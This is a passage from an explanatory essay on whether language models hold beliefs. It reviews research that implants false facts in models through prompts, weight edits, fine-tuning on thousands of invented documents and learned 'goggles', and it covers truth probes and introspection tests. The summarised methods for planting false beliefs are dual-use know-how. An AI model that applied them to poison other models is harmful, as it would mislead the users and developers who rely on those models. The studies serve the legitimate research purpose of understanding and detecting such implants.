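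3. They make several copies of the conversation. In one, a message explains that the archivist often invented dates. In another, the message is about the surveyor, and in a third the user merely says that she finds all this hard to believe.
4. The model makes the same kinds of decision again in every copy.

Using the copies has an advantage over experiments with people, because a person cannot hear two different messages from the same starting point. The researchers can also use the copies to distinguish reliance on a source from the readiness to give way that Sokol and colleagues found.

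| What the model does after the messages | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It stops using only the facts from whichever source the message discredits | It relied on that source |
| It keeps using the facts, though it responds to reliability in other tasks | It treats them as plain fact |
| It stops using all the facts, even when the user only expresses doubt | It gives way to pressure |
| It calls the archive's facts doubtful but still plans by them | What it says has come apart from what it uses |

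Even the result in the first row would not prove that the model had stored the facts as part of beliefs about the archive. It might have stored "the bridge opened in 1936" on its own, kept a separate record of where the date came from, and removed the date when the archive lost credibility. If the revision is quick and complete, the model's decisions will be the same either way.

An experimenter can detect an unfinished revision in people by keeping them busy. The nearest equivalent for a model is to make it decide immediately, without writing any reasoning first. If the model keeps planning around 1936 when it has to answer at once, but drops the date when it can reason first, then the date was probably available to it on its own, and it needed the extra steps to set it aside. If it drops the date even when it has to answer at once, researchers would have to examine its internal states to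 find out how it had stored the date.

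## What training experiments and internal measurements show

When a model's answers alone cannot show how it has stored a claim, researchers can control what every training document says about the claim and its source, then test how much of that context the model retains when the text is no longer in its input. They can also measure its activations, which may differ between two models, or between two occasions, even when the answers are the same.

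### Implanting a fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, gave the model Llama 3.3 70B 24 false facts, usually one at a time. Some were plausible news items, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were blatantly false, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers compared three methods:

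- **Prompting:** they put the fact in the instructions that the model reads before a conversation, using the most effective of 20 persuasive versions.
- **Direct editing:** they changed selected weights to link a subject to a new object, so that the best temperature for baking a cake became 450°F instead of 350°F.
- **Document training:** they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented news articles, textbook pages and other documents that supported the fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

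They then tested how widely the model used the fact, whether it kept the fact when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for things it already knew. Leaving aside the most blatant falsehoods, on which every method did worse, the results were roughly as follows:

| Method | Use in indirectly related tasks | Resistance to challenge | Resemblance to known truths on a standard probe |
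|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Good | Poor | Good |
| Direct editing | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Document training | Good | Good | Good |

Of these measures, use in indirect tasks is closest to Sperber's free use of a belief as a premise. The researchers asked the models to write code for a smart oven, give advice on safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. If a model sets the oven to 450°F when the task doesn't mention a temperature, it has used the false fact as a premise. The prompted model did about as well on this measure as the one trained on documents.

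A plain belief need not resist challenge, since an open-minded person may give one up as soon as she hears a good argument. But a challenge can help show what a belief depends on. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. In another, a second model argued against the false claim for four turns. The prompted model often returned to the truth, whereas the document-trained model often defended the claim with details from the invented documents.

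The prompted model behaved as one would expect if it had accepted 450°F on the authority of its instructions. Its behaviour also fits the model having only supposed that figure and dropped it when asked for its real view. The challenge may also simply have brought back the ordinary temperature, which was still in the model's weights, as the message about the archivist might in the Tarn Bridge case.

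The document-trained model is a better candidate for plain belief, though it was not always consistent. After training on the false law of gravity, it used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Like the teacher with two dates for the end of term, it used different claims in different settings. In general, longer reasoning made little difference to implanted facts. When Slocum and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-32B, reason at length before answering, it seldom switched between the false claim and the true one.

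### Answers without decisions

How a model uses an implanted fact also depends on how varied its training documents were. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made them all paraphrases of one description. The model answered direct questions about the fact almost as well as before, but was much less likely to apply it in indirect tasks. So training can teach a model to assert a claim without making the claim available as a premise across a wide range of tasks.

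Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found a much larger gap. They trained eight models on false claims and compared them with matched models trained on true ones. When asked directly, the models trained on false claims gave the false answer 95.8 to 100% of the time. They then played a game called Guess the Capital, in which a fixed rule turned factual answers into a choice of card. The false training made them choose the card that followed from the false answer only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often.

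A model can therefore assert a falsehood almost every time and still rarely use it in decisions that depend on it. This is weak evidence of a reflective belief, because the result doesn't show that a belief about a source kept the claim separate from the model's other beliefs. The game may just not have prompted the model to recall the claim. When the researchers later trained the models on the truth, the models gave correct answers again but still didn't make the decisions that follow from them. This resembles the doctor who publicly rejects the claim about wine but keeps recommending wine.

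Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on misleading Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The models kept generating statements that people had been arrested for arson, even when the models no longer reproduced the exaggerated number of arrests in the posts. Misleading wording led to these statements even when the researchers kept the number in the training posts at 24. The models had evidently stored the gist separately from the figure, so what a model stores need not be the sentence the experimenter wrote.

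Implanted facts also come up more readily than ordinary knowledge. Without precautions, document-trained models mentioned the implanted fact in answer to distantly related questions, and Slocum and colleagues could detect its influence in activations even when the text was about something else. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes the same bias toward implanted content. Using fewer training documents or adding unrelated text reduced this bias, but could also weaken the implanted belief. A model may bring up a fact unasked without reasoning from it, so these mentions don't show that it uses the fact freely.

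Another experiment produced something like the label in the regress argument. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fine-tuned models on documents about many false facts, each document beginning with its fact inside a tag. The aim was to make the models treat any new fact in such a tag as if they had learned it in their original training. On some tests this came close to training on documents about each fact separately, but on others it fell short. To the extent that it worked, the tag turned a claim into a belief only because training had changed what the model did with tagged claims.

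### Training on claims marked as false

A model would clearly show disquotational incontinence if it read "the archive says that R" thousands of times in training and then treated R as plain fact. Most experiments have used a harder test, in which the text around the claim discredits it instead of supporting it.

Early work suggested that models take account of a statement's source during training. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), models first learned from examples that one tag marked reliable statements and another marked unreliable ones. They were then trained on new statements, each with one of the two tags. When they answered related questions, they treated the new statements with the reliable tag as true to a greater extent than those with the unreliable tag. In Berglund and colleagues' *Taken out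 of context* (2023), two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots, and models learned to follow the outlet that had been right more often.

These results show that a source can affect what a model learns, but not that the model stores the source with the claim. A three-year-old may also believe the more reliable speaker and then forget who spoke. To find out, researchers would have to wait until the model had learned the new statements, then teach it that the trusted tag had become unreliable. If the model then stopped relying on statements it had already accepted, that would show its weights had kept some connection between those statements and their source.

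A source's apparent reliability seems to matter less. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the model believed the implanted facts about equally in all three cases. This result may differ from those of the earlier studies because the models in those studies could learn each source's track record.

Slocum and colleagues found that explicit warnings also had little or no effect on belief in more plausible falsehoods, though they weakened belief in blatant ones. Each training document began by stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, and a longer version of the warning explained which parts were false. When simply shown such a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, however, the model easily recognised that it was false.

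Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found a similar failure in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. One set of documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and another described a dentist in Portland who did not exist. Further sets concerned 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects. Penman trained the model on these documents with and without strong warnings at the beginning and end. He also tried a method of his own, called Goggles, which used no warnings in the documents. The table gives the proportion of later answers that treated the claims as false:

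| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Warnings | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Goggles, "this is fiction" | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Goggles, "Redwood planted this" | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |

The warnings made almost no difference. This goes further than disquotational incontinence, because the model kept claims that the surrounding text labeled as untrue. Penman suggests the warnings may have had little effect because they were short compared with the documents. Training rewards a model for predicting every piece of a document, and only a few of those pieces belong to the warning.

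Penman's scoring may exaggerate how much the model believed. He counted an answer as accepting the claim if it added details consistent with it, such as opening hours for the dentist's surgery. But a person who is asked what Sherlock Holmes kept in his rooms may mention a violin without adding that Holmes is fictional. This doubt applies less to the Sheeran results, because people who ask who won an Olympic race are ordinarily asking about the real world.

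### Making the frame stick

Models can learn to keep a trained claim separate from fact if the training makes them act on how the claim is framed. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that each began by telling it that a set of facts was false but that it must pretend they were true. When the researchers removed this instruction for the test, the model no longer believed the facts. They suggest that training had changed how the model played a role but not its ordinary truthful answers. The medieval physician's claim about bad air was similarly confined to a role, but here the separation was stored in the model's weights.

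Goggles are small networks that alter the adjustments training makes to a model's weights. Penman first had a copy of the model read documents along with a statement that they were fictional, and recorded how it answered questions about them. He then trained the goggles so that a model trained on the documents without the statement would answer the same way. Finally, he used the goggles, without changing them further, while the model trained on documents the goggles had never processed.

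In the version that named a source, the documents were framed as planted by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to test whether models would absorb false claims. Afterwards the model nearly always mentioned this origin when asked whether the content was real, less often when only correcting a factual mistake, and never in answer to the neutral questions. The model could therefore bring up the origin where it was relevant instead of attaching it to every answer.

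This is the best evidence that a model's weights can retain a claim together with a frame that stops the model from asserting it. But Penman trained the networks to behave this way, so the result shows that this is possible and is little evidence of what models do by default. The frame also presented the claim as one to reject, whereas a reflective belief needs a frame that leads the believer to accept it.

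Training a model to assert a falsehood may also differ from training it to accept the falsehood as fact. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two ways of training models on 12 false outcomes where the model had strongly preferred the true one. One data set contained instructions to give the false answer and never admit that it was false. The other described a world in which the outcome had happened, with its consequences, and included statements that the model knew this to be true. The two data sets led to different degrees of *misalignment* (roughly, behaviour that conflicts with what developers want). Models trained to give the same false answer can therefore behave differently elsewhere. This is some reason to distinguish stating R from accepting R, although the data sets also differed in how much narrative they contained.

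### How a truth probe works

A probe might reveal such a difference without waiting for it to affect behaviour. To build one, researchers show a model many statements that they know to be true or false and record some of its activations for each. They then fit a formula that predicts the truth of a statement from these numbers. In a toy version with only two activations, *h*₁ and *h*₂, the formula would be:

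logit(*p*) = *b* + *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂

Here *p* is the probability that the probe assigns to the statement being true, and fitting the probe means choosing *b*, *w*₁ and *w*₂. Suppose that *h*₁ is 1.5 for "Lima is in Peru" and −0.5 for "Lima is in Norway", that *h*₂ is about the same for both, and that fitting gives *b* = −1, *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = 0. The probe then gives "Lima is in Peru" a logit of 2 (a probability of 88%) and "Lima is in Norway" a logit of −2 (12%). If *h*₁ is 1.2 for a new statement, "Oslo is in Norway", its probability is 80%. Real probes use thousands of activations, and researchers test them on topics left out of the fitting.

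In early work, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell found such patterns by training probes on labelled statements, while Collin Burns and his colleagues looked for a pattern that was logically consistent, for example one that did not mark both a statement and its denial as true. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark studied how true and false statements separate along simple directions in a model's activations.

Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that a successful probe may be tracking something other than what the model is convinced of. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) summarises the point by saying that probes may instead detect correctness, coherence or some other correlated feature. In the toy example, a probe that responded only to how familiar a statement was would give the same three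 results, and further tests on capitals would not reveal this.

### What probes detect in implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues' results partly support this objection. They trained a standard probe on 200 general-knowledge questions, then used it on the implanted facts. For most facts, it classified the false claim as true and the original truth as false, whether the model had trained on documents or had only read a prompt. Yet the prompted model often gave up the claim when challenged. The probe may therefore have detected what the model was treating as true in that conversation, which could include suppositions as well as beliefs.

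They also looked for a difference between implanted facts and real knowledge that the standard probe had missed. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and added 20 subjects that they had not implanted. They then trained probes on 59 of the 60 subjects at a time and tested each probe on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the false facts, even those the model had learned from documents. But they missed all five false news items from after the model's original training and three of the five from before it, so they often could not distinguish plausible implanted facts from real knowledge.

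Where the probe did find a difference, it relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. This is intriguing from Sperber's point of view, since one might expect it if the model had stored the claim as "suppose that R". But the probe also relied on features that track how normal a text seems, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages. Slocum and colleagues therefore warn that a detectable difference need not mean that the model disbelieves the claim.

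A probe for plain belief would also have to distinguish what the model takes to be fact from what it takes other people to believe. If a model reads "Peter believes that Lima is in Norway", a probe trained on the model's own knowledge should mark "Lima is in Norway" as false, and a probe trained on what characters in stories think should mark it as something Peter believes. If researchers could alter the pattern the second probe detects and change the model's predictions about Peter without changing the directions it gives to Lima, they would have good evidence that the model represents the two separately. This still would not show a reflective belief, because the model does not itself accept that Lima is in Norway.

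### Answers from weights and answers from context

When a model's training and its context disagree, both answers can sometimes be detected in its activations. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions they could normally answer, along with a false suggestion, such as that the French artist George Auriol had worked in London rather than Paris. As each model reasoned, the researchers copied its activations into a separate run of the same model that began "Sure, I'll tell you about". If that run mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as present in the copied activations. They subtracted the frequency of the false answer from that of the true one, so a positive score meant that the answer learned in training appeared more often.

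| What the context contained | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false answer, from an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false answer, from a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |

Merely mentioning London had much less effect than stating that Auriol worked there. The source also mattered, but citing an encyclopaedia rather than an anonymous Reddit post made less difference than stating the false answer at all. Strengthening the trace of the rejected answer in the model's activations shifted the balance between the answers in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4% of the factual cases. The researchers counted any such shift as a success, even if the model's final answer stayed the same.

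The method can show which answer dominates in the activations, but it can show whether that answer came from the weights or the context only because the two disagree. If the context also said that Auriol worked in Paris, finding "Paris" in the activations would not show which of the two it came from. Finding "London" also does not show whether the model has accepted "Auriol worked in London" or only "the Reddit post says that Auriol worked in London", which is the difference Sperber cares about.

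### Whether models can monitor their own states

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also claim that models can monitor these competing beliefs. They sorted the strength of each answer's trace into low, medium and high, and numbered these levels 1 to 3. They then showed the model 30 questions labelled with these numbers, without explaining what the numbers meant, and asked it to label new ones. On factual questions, Gemma was right 42 to 48% of the time and Llama 46 to 54%, compared with 33% for guessing. When the researchers added a trace of the false answer to Gemma's activations without changing the text, Gemma labelled that answer "high" in 47% of cases, up from 17%.

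In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a model could do this without looking at its own states. They trained simple classifiers on the initial representations of two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome", before the model had processed them in context. The classifiers got 50 to 57% right, so the names alone contain enough information to do the task. One possible explanation is that some names are more common than others, and a model more readily gives up a fact about something obscure. The classifiers probably learned from many more examples than the 30 the models had, so this does not show that the models used the same shortcut. But the models' success is no longer a reason to think they must have looked at their own states.

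The experiment in which Gemma's labels changed is harder to dismiss because the text was the same. Singh and colleagues reply that if Gemma computed its label from the names, adding a trace of one name would disturb that computation too. The altered activations affected the report, but Gemma may not have represented them as its own states.

Singh and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier work at Anthropic, in which Claude models sometimes detected that researchers had added a concept to their activations. They repeated the test with models whose weights are public, and added trials where they changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain topic. In these trials, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported that their activations had been interfered with. The models failed to distinguish the two kinds of trial even when "the text was manipulated" was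 one of the possible answers. They seem to have detected that something was odd, but not whether it was in the prompt or in their activations.

Singh and colleagues also discuss more favourable work. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to classify using randomly chosen feature weights, and the models could then report those weights accurately. But the models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves instead of observing their decisions as they made them. Similarly, a person can know that they usually choose the cheapest wine without noticing why they chose a particular bottle.

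None of this settles whether models can have reflective beliefs, because the beliefs about representations that Sperber requires don't have to be about one's own mind. Mary needs to represent a teacher's statement and take it to be reliable, but she can do this without observing any of her own mental states. If models cannot introspect, that would mainly rule out beliefs that depend on a thought about oneself, such as "I clearly remember that it was raining".

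But Singh and colleagues' distinction between using a state and representing it matters more widely. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too high, which could be right every time without representing its activations as altered. Similarly, a model might rely less on text from Reddit because certain words weaken a connection, without representing the text as something said on Reddit. To have a reflective belief, the model would have to represent the statement as a statement, well enough, for example, to work out that two sources contradict each other and that only one can be right.

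### Comparing activations with behaviour

Behavioural studies also suggest that models separate a claim from its source only partially. *The SMeL Test* (2025) tested whether models could ignore an unreliable source when summarising two texts. When the other text came from Reuters, the unreliable source still influenced 43.1% of summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, 28.8% by GPT-4o and 24.0% by Gemini 2.5 Pro, despite instructions to ignore it. The small differences in activations between reliable and unreliable sources are consistent with this, as is the small discount that models gave to hearsay in Jhang's study.

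Jhang suggests that the words "Someone said that" may lead a model to reason about the fact that someone spoke rather than about what they said. That would be close to Sperber's account of an embedded claim. But the words may also just signal doubt, and in some cases models moved in the opposite direction more often when the text included them. Measuring how strongly "festival" is represented in the activations could not show which explanation is correct.

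The evidence about decisions is harder to reconcile. Smolin and Wilder found that a single estimate predicted many of a capable model's choices about a case, while Tian and Rizoiu found that false facts had little effect on how models played a game, even though the models nearly always asserted them. The models and tasks were different, so the results may not conflict. They may differ because Smolin and Wilder's models had the case in front of them each time, whereas the game required models to recall the facts from their weights. If so, relevant text in context may make a claim more available as a premise than training does, even though the text is easier to remove.

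The missing experiment would present a claim as true in training and later discredit its source. Researchers could repeat the test with the archive and the surveyor, but put both sets of facts in training documents instead of a conversation. They could then train the model on new documents that expose the archivist as a fraud but mention none of his dates. If the model stopped using the archive's facts but kept using the surveyor's, its weights must have preserved some connection between each fact and its source.

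Even then, the model might have stored each fact separately from its source. A probe that could detect "1936", "archive" and "unreliable" in the activations would not settle this, because it would identify the parts but not how the model had combined them.
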